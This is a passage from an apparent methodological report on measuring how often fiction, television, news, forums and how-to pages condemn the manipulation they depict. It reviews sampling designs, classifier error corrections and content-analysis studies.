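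Lee and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about their own correction, an adjusted count. They tested seven language models as judges of chatbot answers, and for all seven, a direct estimate from the same number of human labels would have been more precise. On an easier benchmark, the corrected machine labels did better. *Can Unconfident LLM Annotations Be Used for Confident Conclusions?* (2024) proposes using the model's confidence to choose which texts people should read. This cut the number of human labels needed by more than 25% in tests on stance, politeness and bias.

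### Sampling each genre separately

Stratified sampling divides the texts into groups, called strata, and draws a random sample from each. Genre is the natural choice for the groups, since both the condemnation rate and the classifier's mistakes probably vary by genre. The overall rate is the sum of the genre rates, each multiplied by that genre's share of all depictions.

| Genre | Share of depictions | Condemnation rate |
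|---|---:|---:|
| Fiction | 20% | 30% |
| News | 30% | 70% |
| Forums | 40% | 50% |
| How-to pages | 10% | 10% |

With these figures, the overall rate is 6 + 21 + 20 + 1 = 48%. A researcher who sampled equal numbers from each genre and forgot the weights would report 40%.

Each genre has to be weighted by its share of depictions, which can differ a lot from its share of pages. How-to pages could make up a third of a corpus and still contribute few depictions of manipulation, because most of them cover tasks like fixing a tap. Audits of web data give only the mix of genres, so researchers also have to estimate how common depictions of manipulation are in each genre and how often the texts condemn it.

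In this example, stratifying reduces the overall estimate's margin only slightly, from 3.0 points to 2.8. It is more useful for correcting the classifier's errors. *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation* (Fisch, Maynez and colleagues, 2024) applies a separate correction to each stratum, which helps most when the classifier's accuracy varies between strata. The classifier's recall of 0.50 in fiction would then affect only the fiction estimate, which hand labels from fiction would correct.

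Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, found that a simpler method captures most of the benefit. They used the classifier's scores only to sort texts into ten groups, then sampled each group in proportion to its size and averaged the human labels. In their main tests, adding the best fixed correction reduced the mean squared error by only another 1% to 5%. A condemnation study could group and sample texts this way within each genre.

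Researchers can also take more labels from the groups where texts vary most. A genre in which half the texts condemn manipulation needs more labels than one in which nearly none do. But researchers have to guess the variation in advance, and Liu and colleagues found that this can backfire when the classifier is confident and wrong. A classifier that misses implied condemnation might suggest that fiction hardly ever condemns manipulation, so researchers would label too little of it. *A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation* (2024) also found that uneven allocation helped a lot on some tasks and hurt on others. Proportional sampling is the safer default for estimating the overall rate, but small genres then need extra labels if researchers want precise rates for them too.

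### How many pages would people have to read?

For a simple random sample of depictions that people label without mistakes, the number needed for a 95% margin of error m is

n = 1.96² × c × (1 − c) ÷ m²

The number of depictions needed, n, is largest when c is 50%, so 50% is the sensible value to plan for. If a small share of pages depict manipulation, people have to read many more than n pages to find enough depictions.

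| Margin of error | Depictions needed | Random pages, if 2% depict manipulation | Random pages, if 0.5% do |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| ±5 points | 385 | 19,000 | 77,000 |
| ±3 points | 1,070 | 53,000 | 213,000 |
| ±1 point | 9,600 | 480,000 | 1.9 million |

At one minute per page, reading 53,000 pages would take one person about five months of full-time work. That is a lot of work but feasible for a single overall rate. A margin of 3 points in each of four genres would require about 4,280 depictions, and the margin on the difference between any two genres would still be about 4.2 points. Adjusted counts need even more labels for the same margin, because the correction divides the sampling error by tpr − fpr. With the classifier from the first example, 1,070 depictions give a margin of at least 4.6 points.

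Several incidents from the same text give a less precise estimate than the same number from different texts, because an author who condemns one lie will probably condemn the next. Suppose researchers collect 1,070 incidents, ten from each of 107 novels. If the correlation between incidents in the same novel is 0.3, the sample is only as informative as about 290 independent incidents, and the margin of error grows from 3 percentage points to 5.8.

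Researchers can estimate the uncertainty in the rate by recalculating it many times on random selections of whole documents. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) did this 10,000 times with 82 scientific papers. It also varied the classifier's estimated error rates each time, so the resulting margins covered uncertainty about both the sample of papers and the error rates. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) provides software for planning the sample size when using prediction-powered inference.

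A detector can reduce the amount of reading if researchers use it only to decide which pages to sample more often. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system at Pinterest. The system selects risky-looking posts more often, then divides each selected post's contribution by its chance of selection so that risky posts aren't overcounted. Its samples contained 6 to 11 times as many violations as samples drawn without the risk score. With similar gains, researchers could find 1,070 depictions of manipulation in roughly 5,000 to 9,000 pages.

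This also corrects for detectors' probable bias towards condemned manipulation, as long as every page has some chance of selection. However, a depiction the detector nearly missed can count for hundreds of others. In Dobi and colleagues' simulation, using the risk score narrowed the margin by 46%, but using its fourth power made the margin 2.9 times as wide as using the score itself. If most uncondemned manipulation has low scores, a few such pages could dominate the estimate, so 1,070 depictions found this way may give a margin wider than 3 points.

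### When the people disagree

These corrections bring the classifier's rate closer to the rate human labellers would give, but the human rate may also be wrong. Yeste and Rosso's annotators agreed only moderately (an alpha of 0.486) before curators reviewed their work. At that level of agreement, two people labelling a sample in which about half the texts condemn manipulation would disagree on about one text in four.

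The formula for a classifier's mistakes also applies to human labellers. If the true rate is 20% and a labeller gets a random 10% of texts wrong, the measured rate will be 0.20 × 0.90 + 0.80 × 0.10 = 26%. A majority vote of three such labellers would reduce the measured rate to about 22%, assuming their mistakes are independent. Dobi and colleagues use three-person votes to check their system. But voting won't help if all three labellers overlook the same kind of implied condemnation.

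Small differences between groups are especially sensitive to labeling errors. In *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026), two raters disagreed on 57 of 1,200 labels, or just under 5%. Changing seven of the 600 labels behind one comparison would have erased the difference between the two groups.

Systematic disagreement is worse than random errors because a larger sample does not reduce it. In the study of German moralizations, experts and student assistants differed by about 14 points, which would far exceed a 3-point sampling margin.

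Rates can also differ between groups of texts because different teams labelled them. In Yeste and Rosso's data, a separate team labelled each language, and the share of sentences labelled with any value ranged from 30% in French and English to 86% in Hebrew. Correcting each language with its own team's labels preserves that team's labelling habits along with any real differences. A study of condemnation would have the same problem if literary scholars labelled the novels and journalists labelled the news. The same people should therefore label a mixture of genres, and the study should publish each person's rate for each genre with the combined rate.

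## How often fiction and television punish or criticise manipulation

Researchers have coded television by hand for decades, mostly out of concern that children copy what they watch. They record who harms whom, and whether the culprit gains or suffers for it. Nobody seems to have done this for manipulation as such, but several teams have done it for gossip and exclusion, for lies, or for wrongdoing in general. One team found that 13% of acts led to punishment and another that 65% of wrongdoers were punished, though much of that gap probably comes from how they counted.

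The category nearest to manipulation is relational aggression, which means hurting someone by spreading rumours, excluding them or using a friendship against them. Some researchers prefer the broader term indirect aggression. *The effects of viewing indirect aggression on television* (Coyne, 2003) describes both as manipulative and often covert. Both only partly overlap with manipulation. Someone who sulks until a friend gives in is manipulating the friend, but openly leaving a classmate out of a party involves no deception or hidden pressure. Coders would also miss a salesman who lies about the stock but means his customers no harm, because they usually look for an intent to harm.

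### Gossip, exclusion and guilt trips on television

The most detailed figures come from Linder and Lyle (2011), *A Content Analysis of Indirect, Verbal, and Physical Aggression in Television Programs*. They asked 99 American girls aged 10 or 11 to name their three favourite programmes, then recorded an hour of each of the 77 that were still available. They defined indirect aggression as trying to damage someone's reputation, status or relationships, or using relationships to manipulate or hurt. Their checklist had 30 such behaviours, including pretending to be hurt or angry to make someone feel bad. Two people coded every programme and had to settle every disagreement, so there is no agreement score from which to judge how hard the coding was.

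The 77 hours contained 1,234 aggressive acts, about 283 of them indirect. The coders recorded a punishment if the act had a bad result for the perpetrator, immediately or later, and a reward if the perpetrator gained something by it. Only 13% of the indirect acts were punished. More than a quarter were rewarded, about twice as many as were punished, and more than half had no consequences either way.

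Coders rated about 95% of the indirect and verbal acts as unjustified, but this doesn't show that the programmes condemned nearly all of them. The coders called an act justified only if the programme presented it as self-defence or as necessary for a greater good, and they called every other act unjustified. If a character spreads a rumour because she's bored, the act counts as unjustified even if the scene treats it as harmless fun.

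British television was apparently more lenient. *Indirect aggression in the media* (Coyne and Archer, 2004) counted 9.3 acts of indirect aggression an hour in programmes popular with British adolescents, compared with 3.7 in Linder and Lyle's sample. The British programmes often justified and rewarded these acts. Coyne's thesis also reports that television rewarded and justified indirect aggression more than physical or verbal aggression, though it may well describe the same programmes. Linder and Lyle adapted their checklist from Coyne and Archer's, so the choice of programmes probably explains much of the difference. Coyne and Archer found the most indirect aggression in soap operas, and none of the American girls named a soap opera.

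Martins and Wilson (2012), in *Mean on the Screen*, coded 150 episodes of the 50 programmes most popular with American children aged 2 to 11. They found social aggression in 92% of them, at a rate of 14 incidents an hour. This is nearly four times the rate Linder and Lyle found, but Martins and Wilson's category seems to be wider, which would help explain the difference. *Social bullying prevalent in children's television, study finds* (2012), a press release about the study, mentions insults and name-calling. An insult to someone's face usually isn't manipulation, so these results are less relevant than the 92% figure suggests.

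Compared with physical aggression, social aggression more often came from attractive characters and more often brought neither reward nor punishment. Attractive characters who used it rarely suffered for it. Social aggression was also more likely to appear in a humorous context, and Martins adds in the Center for Scholars & Storytellers' *Media and Relational Aggression Among Youth* that most incidents were meant to be funny. Humour makes stance harder to label because a joke can be at the expense of the schemer or the victim. Martins and Wilson (2011) found in *Genre Differences in the Portrayal of Social Aggression in Programs* that reality shows differed from the other three genres in both the amount and context of social aggression, so a pooled rate depends on how much reality television the sample contains.

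Animated films seem to distinguish right from wrong more clearly. Coyne and Whitehead (2008), in *Indirect Aggression in Animated Disney Films*, counted 9.23 acts of indirect aggression an hour, which tended to be unjustified and to come from "bad" characters. When the sea witch in *The Little Mermaid* tricks the heroine into giving up her voice, viewers know that the trick is wicked before anybody comments on it. A labeller who looked only for spoken criticism would miss this implicit condemnation.

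### Novels and teen films

The only one of these studies that used books is *A Mean Read* (2011), in which Coyne, Callister and colleagues coded 40 adolescent novels from the *New York Times* bestseller list of June and July 2008. Relational and verbal aggression were more frequent than physical aggression, and most aggression had no consequences. The finding about consequences combines all kinds of aggression, so it doesn't give a rate for relational aggression. But physical aggression can't account for all the cases without consequences, because it was the least common kind.

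Novels enter a pretraining corpus as complete text, which makes this study more relevant than any of the television research, but it covers only forty commercially successful novels from a single summer, all written for teenagers. A novel can also condemn an act that has no consequences. Many novels for teenagers have a first-person narrator, who can admit "I knew it was a rotten thing to do" in the same sentence as the lie. A codebook based on consequences could easily miss this, so measuring condemnation by consequences may understate it more in novels than on television.

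*Two sides to the same coin* (Coyne, Stockdale and Nelson, 2012) reviews research on aggression in the media and describes books as an understudied medium. There still seems to be no comparable study of adult novels or fan fiction.

*Real Life Bullying Could Be Influenced by TV Storylines, Study Says* (Sparks, 2016) reports that Halie Foell Stout studied 90 top-grossing teen films from 1980 to 2009 and found relational aggression in 94% of them. The films generally presented it as unjustified and not funny, but they also showed it being rewarded. A researcher would therefore find approval or condemnation of relational aggression in these films depending on whether they coded only outcomes or only justification.

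*Mean Girls* (2004) both rewards and punishes manipulation. Cady, who is new at her school, pretends to befriend Regina, the leader of a clique, to bring her down. She gives Regina high-calorie bars and tells her they will help her lose weight. The trick works, and the film plays it for laughs. Cady later loses her real friends and apologises in front of the school. *From Heathers to Mean Girls* (2008), a study of relational aggression in such films, concludes that they present it as normal for girls and leave it to one empowered girl to stop it. A labeller who could choose only "condemning" or "approving" would have to misrepresent this mixed stance.

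### Lies in family sitcoms

Lying is more central to manipulation than gossip is, though not every lie is manipulative. In *Lying in Familial Relationships as Portrayed in Domestic Sitcoms Since the Recession*, Bressler (2014) recorded 589 lies in 84 episodes of Disney-owned sitcoms about American families, about seven per episode. Family members who lied to outsiders for money tended to be rewarded, while those who lied to build or keep a relationship tended to be punished.

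This reverses how most people would judge real life, where swindling a stranger is worse than fibbing to please a girlfriend. The difference is probably because sitcom audiences side with the family. Tricking a landlord or a boss is a win for the characters they like, whereas a lie between husband and wife threatens the household, so the plot has to expose it before the episode ends. If this pattern is common in comedy, whether a text condemns a lie may depend more on who the victim is than on how much harm the lie does.

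An older study of television families found that the most common lies were meant to spare other people, and that most lies went undetected. Characters can't criticise a lie they don't know about, so an undetected lie is less likely to draw an explicit judgement, though the writers can still signal disapproval in other ways. A lie told out of kindness may not deserve criticism at all. Including every white lie would therefore lower the condemnation rate.

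Sitcoms aren't unusual in how much lying they contain. In *Positive and Negative Themes Depicted in Television Shows Targeted Toward Adolescents* (2023), dishonesty was the most common negative theme, at 5.3 occurrences an hour, ahead of cursing and selfishness.

### Wrongdoing of every kind on Dutch television

The highest punishment rate comes from a study of Dutch prime-time television in the spring of 2012. Forty trained students coded 485 programmes, including news, entertainment and fiction. For each of 3,993 people and characters, they recorded whether the person broke the law, a professional rule or a social norm, and what happened as a result. A second coder checked about a fifth of the programmes, and agreement was very high, with alphas from 0.91 to 1.00. However, many of the judgements were easy, because the coders classed 61% of the people as morally neutral, a group that includes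 reporters and weather presenters.

| What happened to the wrongdoer | Share of 720 wrongdoers |
|---|---:|
| Punished | 64.7% |
| No consequences | 27.1% |
| Mixed consequences | 5.1% |
| Rewarded | 3.1% |

Bad characters who broke the law were always punished, while morally ambivalent characters, who mostly broke social or professional rules, more often went unpunished. Some manipulation, such as fraud, is illegal, but a husband who uses guilt to keep his wife at home breaks only a social norm. The overall rate of punishment therefore probably overstates how often everyday manipulation is punished.

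Television news contributed little to the result. The news and information category, which also included documentaries and consumer programmes, had 1,587 of the people, but only 81 of them did anything wrong. Coders classed 86% of the people in this category as neutral. About half of all wrongdoers were in fiction.

The codebook probably raised the punishment rate as well. Coders could record a transgression only if it was unambiguous or if other people in the programme condemned it, so they didn't count ambiguous acts that nobody objected to. Suppose half of all wrongdoers were punished, and the coders noticed 90% of those but only 50% of the others. The observed rate would be 0.45 ÷ (0.45 + 0.25), or 64%, which is almost exactly what they found. The 90% and 50% are invented, but they show that a modest bias could add 14 points. Automatic detectors are probably biased in the same way.

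The definition of a "bad" character has a similar problem. A character counted as bad only if they committed severe transgressions and others judged them for it. A villain whom nobody in the programme criticised might not have counted, so it is less surprising that the bad lawbreakers never escaped punishment.

### How television treats physical violence

Physical violence makes a useful comparison because researchers have studied it on a much larger scale. Wilson's *National Television Violence Study* covers a sample of more than 8,000 hours of American television, taken from 23 channels between 1994 and 1997. More than 50 students a year coded the programmes after about 60 hours of training, and they agreed at least 80% of the time on nearly every measure. They counted only physical harm or credible threats of it, so the data exclude manipulation that involves neither, such as ruining a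 rival with a forged letter.

*Violence on American Television* (Hwang, 2001), which reanalyses the project's third year, explains that coders judged a perpetrator's character for each violent interaction, rewards and punishments for each scene, and the overall message for each programme. The answers differ widely. In 29% of violent scenes, someone showed remorse, criticised the violence or suffered a penalty at the time. More than a third of violent programmes had a bad character who was never punished, so punishment could have come later in up to two thirds. Fewer than 5% of violent programmes had an antiviolence message.

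The 29% figure is the closest to a condemnation rate in these studies because it includes spoken criticism as well as punishment, but it leaves out implied disapproval and anything said in a later scene. The 5% figure is based on nearly the strictest possible definition, under which a text condemns violence only if condemning it is a theme of the whole work. Applying both definitions to manipulation could give results that differ just as much.

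Fiction and television are especially lenient towards heroes. Hwang cites a 1987 study by Potter and Ware in which prime-time programmes rewarded 92% of heroes' violent acts and presented 97% as justified. Heroes also deceive people, as when a detective goes undercover or a prisoner fools the guards. If writers treat these deceptions as leniently as heroic violence, a broad definition of manipulation will include a lot of deception that the audience is meant to approve of.

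The evidence is mixed on whether television treats manipulation more leniently than violence. Coyne told Sparks that programmes present physical violence as negative and abnormal but social bullying as more normal. However, Linder and Lyle found that 13% of physical acts and 13% of indirect acts led to punishment.

### Why the rates differ so much

| Study | What was counted | Punished |
|---|---|---:|
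| Linder and Lyle | Acts of indirect aggression | 13% |
| *National Television Violence Study* | Scenes of physical violence | 29% (includes criticism and remorse) |
| Dutch prime-time study | People who did something wrong | 65% |

Counting acts gives a lower rate than counting people because someone who manipulates many times is often punished only once. Suppose that 100 characters each tell five manipulative lies, and that 65 of them are eventually caught and punished, each for a single lie. The punishment rate is 65% by character but only 13% by act. A difference that large could account for the whole gap between the Dutch study and Linder and Lyle's, but the real effect is probably smaller because five acts per character is too many. The programmes in Linder and Lyle's study that showed any indirect acts averaged about five an hour, usually spread across several characters.

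A rate based on short extracts will also usually miss punishments that come late in a story. Linder and Lyle counted delayed punishments, but they recorded only one hour of each programme, and a drama can take a whole season to expose a schemer. Someone who coded only the scene in which Cady hands over the bars would record a successful trick and miss her apology and the loss of some friends by the end of the film.

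More serious acts might also attract more punishment, as the Dutch results suggest. But in Linder and Lyle's sample, physical acts such as punching led to punishment as often as indirect acts such as spreading rumours, which are generally less serious. This may be because nearly a third of the physical acts were justified, compared with about 5% of the indirect ones. Writers have no reason to punish a hero for punching a villain, even though the act is serious.

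Secrecy may reduce the punishment rate for manipulation in particular. Linder and Lyle found that verbal aggression led to punishment more often than expected, given the overall rate. Someone who is insulted hears it and can answer back immediately, but the target of a rumour may never find out who started it, and someone who gives in to a guilt trip may not realise it was one. If so, a character's criticism will tend to come long after the act, when the truth comes out, or not at all.

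A punishment rate can't substitute for a condemnation rate, but these punishment rates differ in how tightly they constrain it. The next table assumes that stories condemn 90% of the manipulation they punish, and shows how the overall condemnation rate depends on how often they condemn the manipulation they don't punish.

| Share of unpunished manipulation that the text condemns | Condemnation rate if 13% is punished | Condemnation rate if 65% is punished |
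|---:|---:|---:|
| 10% | 20% | 62% |
| 50% | 55% | 76% |
| 90% | 90% | 90% |

If the true punishment rate is 13%, the condemnation rate is still almost unknown, because a text can also condemn the 87% of acts that go unpunished. None of these studies measured how often that happens. Researchers could measure it with fairly little work by taking acts that have already been coded and recording whether the narrator or any character treats each one as wrong. *All joking aside* (Van der Wal, 2022) describes a suitable collection of more than 15,000 hand-coded scenes from Dutch teenagers' favourite shows. Part of the project coded indirect aggression separately and recorded whether it was rewarded, punished or justified.

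### From the screen to a text corpus

These studies are a poor sample of the fiction in a pretraining corpus. Most cover American or British works for children and teenagers, and even the Dutch study's fiction and entertainment came largely from the US or other English-speaking countries. The violence data are about 30 years old, and the novels date from 2008. The studies of indirect aggression are also not very independent of one another. Coyne worked on the British television study, the novels and the Disney films, Stout was her student, and Linder and Lyle adapted her checklist. If that checklist leaves out a common kind of manipulation, most of this research will have missed it.

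Training text represents films and television only through scripts, subtitles, summaries and discussion, which preserve different evidence of whether a work condemns manipulation. Subtitles include a friend saying "that was a horrible thing to do", but usually not the look on the victim's face, which a script may describe in a stage direction. A plot summary includes the ending but omits most of the incidents before it, so the punishment rate in summaries may be closer to the share of manipulative characters who are punished than to the share of manipulative acts that are. A summary may also describe the manipulation without any judgement, as in "Cady tricks Regina into eating high-calorie bars."

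A study of the subtitles of eight Netflix series for teenagers shows how much working only from text can change what researchers find. The study found more references to physical aggression and insults than to spreading rumours, and the most common aggressive word was "kill". But characters say "my mum will kill me" when nobody is in danger, and subtitles don't record a character giving a friend the silent treatment.

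## Judgement in news, forums and how-to pages

Novels and films usually judge the manipulation they depict, but in news, forums and how-to pages the depiction and the judgement are often separate. A reporter leaves the judgement to a court or a victim, and a forum poster leaves it to the people who reply. The only sign of a how-to page's attitude may be whether it is written to help the manipulator or the target. The condemnation rate in these genres therefore depends heavily on whose judgements are counted.

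### Reporters leave the blame to other people

News stories about manipulation mostly cover fraud, scams, corruption and, more recently, coercive control (a pattern of domination in a relationship), which became a crime in England and Wales in December 2015. Reporters seldom say that the conduct was wrong. Iedema, Feez and White (1994), in *Appraisal and Journalistic Discourse*, call this impersonal style "reporter voice" and contrast it with the "writer voice" of columns. Calling somebody's behaviour "insensitive" or "morally bankrupt" moves a text from hard news into comment.

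One example is an Australian report of a failed bank raid. It describes a tearful, pregnant teller after her fourth hold-up and ends by reporting that a man has been charged. It never says that robbing a bank is wrong, but few readers would think it neutral about the robbery.

White (2009), in *Media power and the rhetorical potential of the “hard news” report*, separates judgements that a text states from judgements that it invites. "He cruelly deceived the widow" states a judgement. "He took her savings even though she had told him they were for her husband's funeral" invites the same judgement, and "even though" prompts the reader to make it. "He took £9,000 from the widow, who was 81" gives only facts and leaves the reader to react. A codebook has to specify where condemnation begins on this scale from stated judgement to bare fact. The more factual the sentences it counts as condemnation,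 the more the label depends on the reader's own values.

Some words that express a judgement aren't about right and wrong. Iedema and colleagues distinguish judgements of honesty and ethics from judgements of ability. A reporter who calls a scam "sophisticated" is making a positive judgement of the scammers' ability.

Quoted judgements can also mislead labellers. White analysed a *Daily Mail* report on Randy Ingram, the warden of a council caravan site, who won £203,000 for stress at work. The reporter never accuses Ingram of exploiting the system, but quotes a neighbour who says he has "taken advantage of the laws of society" and a consultant who compares such claims to a lottery. The council hadn't contested the claim, so a labeller who counted every quoted accusation would record condemnation of manipulation that may never have happened.

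### Naming a culprit without moralizing

The clearest figures on moral comment in this kind of news come from *Generic Frames in Corruption Scandals in Chile (2015–2019)* (Tagle, 2021), in which coders answered yes-or-no questions about 498 items from two newspapers and six news websites. The items covered six scandals, including tax fraud with false invoices and price-fixing by supermarkets. More than 96% of the items suggested that some person or group was responsible, but moral comment was much rarer.

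Three of the questions measured moral comment: whether the item had a moral message, whether it referred to morality or religion, and whether it told people how to behave. The average score was 0.29 for the newspapers and 0.50 for the websites. The scores vary too much to lie on a scale from 0 to 1, so they are probably counts of yes answers out of three. If so, at most 29% of the newspaper items and 50% of the online ones contained any moral comment. For one newspaper, *La Tercera*, the limit is 13%.

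An article can condemn a fraud without a moral message in this sense, for instance by saying that officials "looted" a fund, so the condemnation rate could be well above these limits. But the gap between 96% and 29% shows how much a labeller would overcount by treating every named culprit as condemned.

Chinese newspapers also criticise selectively. In *Evaluating news actors in Chinese hard news reporting*, Huan (2017) examined 485 reports on food safety and 129 on earthquakes, and marked the words used to judge people. Of 283 negative ethical judgements, 279 were aimed at those who had caused the danger, such as food producers, and only one at an official or professional. Some of the conduct was deceptive. For example, Huan counted "faked" as an ethical judgement when a report said that someone produced faked soy sauce. The 279 judgements could appear in at most 58% of the food-safety reports,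 and in fewer if some reports contained several.

The news articles that Lei and colleagues labelled for moral judgement can't give a condemnation rate for manipulation. "Cheating" was one of their most common labels, covering 2,445 events, or about a quarter of all those with a moral judgement. But the label also includes discrimination and other unfair treatment, and many of the articles are about subjects like abortion, immigration and elections. Articles from centrist outlets contained a smaller share of moral judgements than articles from the left or right, so the mix of outlets in a corpus probably affects its condemnation rate.

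### Does quoted condemnation count?

Sun, Sang and Tan (2025), in *Media frames and cybercrime*, coded 254 Malaysian articles about cybercrime, a category that includes online fraud, harassment and false information. The sample had 210 straight news stories, 34 columns and 10 letters. Government bodies made up 61% of the sources. The most common theme was preventing and fighting cybercrime, which appeared in 156 articles, while only 43 dealt with court cases or new laws.

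Sun and colleagues didn't code condemnation, but their mix of articles is a useful example. Suppose all 254 articles depict scams and use a word like "scam" or "fraud". Suppose also that every column and letter condemns the scam, that no straight report condemns it in the reporter's own voice, and that half of the straight reports quote somebody who condemns it.

| What counts as condemnation | Articles that condemn | Rate |
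|---|---:|---:|
| The writer's own explicit judgement | 44 | 17% |
| Quoted judgements as well | 149 | 59% |
| Loaded words such as "scam" as well | 254 | 100% |

There is a good case for counting quotations. *News is More than a Collection of Facts* (Liscio, Lorandi and Murukannaiah, 2025) argues that journalists frame a story partly by choosing to quote morally charged words. In one article, campaign groups condemn an American climate plan in strong terms. "The NGOs criticized the US plan" would be an accurate summary but would lose the force of what they said. A language model also trains on the quoted words, whether or not the reporter agrees with them.

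Journalists also quote people they disagree with. White notes that the verb "says" doesn't show whether the reporter agrees with the speaker, but that giving one side far more space can suggest agreement with it. Labellers who record whose judgement an article reports should therefore also note whether it quotes anybody who defends the manipulation.

Shortening an article can also remove its condemnation. Liscio and colleagues had language models summarise 60 news articles in up to 200 words. With an ordinary prompt, Llama-3-70B's summaries kept an average of 5.9 of the words that annotators had marked as moral. When the prompt listed those words and asked the model to preserve them, the average rose to 10.0. A corpus that includes machine-written news summaries may therefore contain less condemnation than the original articles.

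### Blaming someone else

Harsh coverage of a fraud doesn't always blame the fraudster. Ras (2017) analysed a decade of newspaper reporting on corporate fraud and found that it generally relieved the corporations of responsibility and blamed regulators instead, portraying them as both too harsh on business and too lenient.

AARP and the FINRA Foundation's *Blame and Shame in the Context of Financial Fraud* (2022) argues that Americans too often hold fraud victims responsible for the crime. AARP, an organisation for older Americans, gives the headline "Americans Swindled in $13M Wine Investment Scam" as an example of wording that subtly blames victims. The headline is about the victims and doesn't mention who swindled them. A labeller would probably still treat "swindled" and "scam" as condemning the act, and a headline can do that while also making the victims look foolish.

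Lloyd and Ramon compared coverage of domestic abuse in two British newspapers from 2001–2 and 2011–12, and found that the papers tended to treat abusers more harshly when the victim fitted the picture of an "ideal" victim, meaning someone respectable and blameless. Domestic abuse often involves violence, so this may not hold for manipulation alone.

McGorrery and McMahon (2021), in *Prosecuting controlling or coercive behaviour in England and Wales*, studied the new offence through media reports. Such reports are likely to mention a charge or conviction, and sometimes a judge's remarks. A husband who isolates his wife but never faces prosecution is unlikely to make the news. News may therefore condemn coercive control more often than other genres simply because it covers the cases that reached court.

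### Asking strangers for a verdict

Forum users usually describe manipulation in the first person, as something they did or that happened to them. They may judge it themselves, but many ask other people to. The Reddit community r/AmItheAsshole exists for this purpose. A user describes a conflict, and others reply with a verdict such as "YTA" (the poster is in the wrong) or "NTA" (the poster isn't). They often add their reasons, which *Morality in the mundane* (2023) uses to study everyday moral reasoning.

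For *Scruples*, Lourie, Le Bras and Choi (2020) collected 32,766 of these stories and 626,714 verdicts from late 2018 and early 2019. The table gives the distribution for a subset of about 52,000 verdicts.

| Who is in the wrong? | Share of verdicts |
|---|---:|
| Somebody else in the story | 54.4% |
| The poster | 29.8% |
| Nobody | 8.9% |
| Everybody | 4.8% |
| Not enough information | 2.1% |

So 89% of the verdicts blame at least one person, which is unsurprising on a forum whose users come to give verdicts.

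Verdicts in a larger recent collection also favour the poster. Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, gathered 22,451 posts from the second half of 2024 with 684,360 replies. They report that 63% of verdicts were "NTA" and 27% "YTA", which adds up to 90%. They also report that these two verdicts make up 98.6% of the total, so at least one of the figures must be wrong.

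None of these collections seems to report verdicts separately for lying or manipulation. *Mapping Topics in 100,000 Real-life Moral Dilemmas* (2022) sorts posts by topics like family, money and work, but people can lie about any of these. Russo and colleagues came slightly closer by using a classifier to find the values that commenters appealed to in a smaller set of 1,618 dilemmas. Honesty made up 3.5% of all values mentioned, but this doesn't show how many of the stories involved a lie.

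Even with a breakdown, a verdict is about a person's part in the whole conflict and may not address the manipulation. Suppose a poster pretends to be a buyer to recover a stolen bicycle. A verdict of "NTA" would approve of the trick, but if the thief had tricked the poster, the same verdict would probably condemn it. Now suppose posts about manipulation had the same distribution of verdicts as the table. Then 35% of the verdicts would condemn the manipulator if that was always the poster, and 59% would if it was always somebody else.

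### When the judgement is in the replies

Counting threads that contain any condemnation gives a higher rate than counting condemning verdicts. The median story in the *Scruples* collection has eight verdicts. If each verdict had an independent 35% chance of condemning the poster, about 97% of threads that size would contain at least one that did. A rule that labels a thread as condemning whenever one verdict is would therefore label nearly every thread that way, even though most verdicts took the poster's side.

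The real figure is lower because verdicts on the same story tend to agree. Some stories are clear-cut, and commenters may also influence one another. *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (Chen, Shin and colleagues, 2026) tested this influence with 2,159 people and 135 dilemmas from the forum. Each participant gave a verdict on two dilemmas and could later revise it. Among those who saw the percentage split of the Reddit verdicts, without any arguments, 15.9% of responses changed sides or became less confident, compared with 5.3% in a control group. Eight verdicts in a thread therefore carry less information than eight verdicts from people judging alone.

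How a corpus stores the thread can matter even more. Suppose someone writes, "I told my sister that Mum had promised me the ring. She hadn't. AITA?" and the top reply is "YTA, give it back." If the corpus keeps the thread as one document, that document depicts a lie and condemns it. If the corpus stores each comment separately, the post depicts a lie without condemning it. The reply condemns the lie but doesn't describe it, so it is left out of the rate, which covers only texts that depict manipulation. Dropping the replies has the same effect on the rate, but then the model never trains on the judgement.

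Editing can also add condemnation to the post itself. Posters can change their text after reading the replies, so Lourie and colleagues used the original version, which a bot saves in the comments. An ordinary web scrape may instead collect a later version that ends with "Edit: you're right, I've apologised to her".

Verdicts from this forum probably reach language models. Russo and colleagues say that models train extensively on Reddit, including this community. To disguise the forum's posts before testing models on them, they had GPT-4o-mini rewrite each one without the forum's usual language, then asked it three times whether the rewritten post came from the forum. It answered no all three times for only 7.2% of the rewritten posts. The model may have inferred the source from the subject matter, since a quarrel about a wedding is typical of the forum whatever the wording.

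### Forums with other standards

Most forums don't ask members to judge people's behavior. A reply to a post about a tactic for closing a sale is more likely to discuss whether it works than whether it is wrong, and on a forum where people share seduction tactics, a story about deceiving someone on a date may earn congratulations. The estimate has to include these replies along with the disapproving ones, because leaving them out would inflate the rate of condemnation.

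*Investigating Human Values in Online Communities* (Borenstein, Arora and colleagues, 2024) compares Reddit communities using two classifiers. One detects whether a post is relevant to a given value, and the other detects whether it supports or opposes that value. The paper applies both to more than six million posts from about 12,000 communities. A later version in the thesis *Revisiting Noise in Natural Language Processing for Computational Social Science* (2025) covers nine million posts and comments, so it is more useful for finding judgements in replies.

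The values come from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, whose list has ten, including conformity, security and achievement. The results can show a community's attitudes. Posts in the Vegan and AbolishTheMonarchy communities, for example, were very negative about conformity. But honesty isn't a separate value on the list, and a community can approve of achievement without approving of lying to get it. To measure condemnation, researchers would have to ask about a particular act rather than a general value.

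A separate rate for each community would be more informative than one rate for all forums. Suppose 90% of the depictions of manipulation in a support group for abuse victims condemn it, compared with 10% in a seduction forum. If the two contain equal numbers of depictions, the combined rate is 50%, which is far from the rate in either. The combined rate would also rise to 90% if a developer's filter for sexual content removed the seduction forum.

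### How-to pages: whom is the advice for?

A how-to page may describe a manipulative tactic to teach readers to use it, or to teach them to recognise and resist it. The wording can be similar in both cases.

| Tactic | Advice to the manipulator | Advice to the target |
|---|---|---|
| False deadline | "Add a countdown clock and restart it for every visitor." | "Reload the page. If the clock restarts, the deadline isn't real." |
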